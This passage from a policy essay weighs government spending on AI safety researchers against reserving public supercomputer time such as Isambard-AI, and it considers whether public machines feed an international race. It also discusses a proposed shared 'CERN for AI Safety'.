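The Georgetown survey suggests that skilled people may be scarcer than chips. AI safety is a small field, and companies can pay its best engineers far more than a university can. A government with £3 million may well achieve more by spending it on thirty more researchers at £100,000 a year than on 5% of Isambard-AI.

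But a government that already owns a supercomputer does not face quite that choice, because it has already paid for the chips and cannot turn a share of them into salaries unless it sells the time. In addition, some good teams have people and money but too little compute. Charitable donors fund Geodesic's work, yet the group still had to leave repeat runs out of *Alignment Pretraining* because of their cost.

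The best programmes provide both computing time and support. The Alignment Project combines grants, compute and advice from AISI's own researchers, and Geodesic thanked Isambard-AI's staff for help with technical problems. If a government reserved computing time without paying for any support, much of that time would probably go unused.

### Public machines and the race between countries

Another objection is that public supercomputers encourage countries to compete. If Britain announces a machine for AI, France may want a larger one, and each may then be less willing to slow down for safety. Reserving compute for safety research could make this worse by giving ministers a respectable reason to buy more chips.

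Setting aside part of an existing machine adds no chips, so the objection applies mainly to new purchases. Even a new public machine in one country is tiny compared with what companies buy, and is unlikely to alarm anyone watching the private data centres. A machine of 100,000 chips or more in a government laboratory could cause alarm, particularly if it were also used for military work.

Secrecy would increase the danger. Sastry and colleagues compare it to the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of the Soviet arsenal created pressure in the United States to build more missiles. A government that publishes what its supercomputer does gives rivals less reason to assume the worst. But openness can also intensify a race, for instance if it reveals that a rival is only slightly ahead.

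Sastry and colleagues also discuss a "CERN for AI Safety", in which countries would share a large machine for research on understanding and controlling AI, much as they share the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries could increase their contributions gradually as they came to trust one another, and withhold them if they had concerns about safety. Such a project could concentrate a great deal of power in one institution. EuroHPC could first try a modest version, in which each member gives 1% of its computing time to a common pool for safety research.
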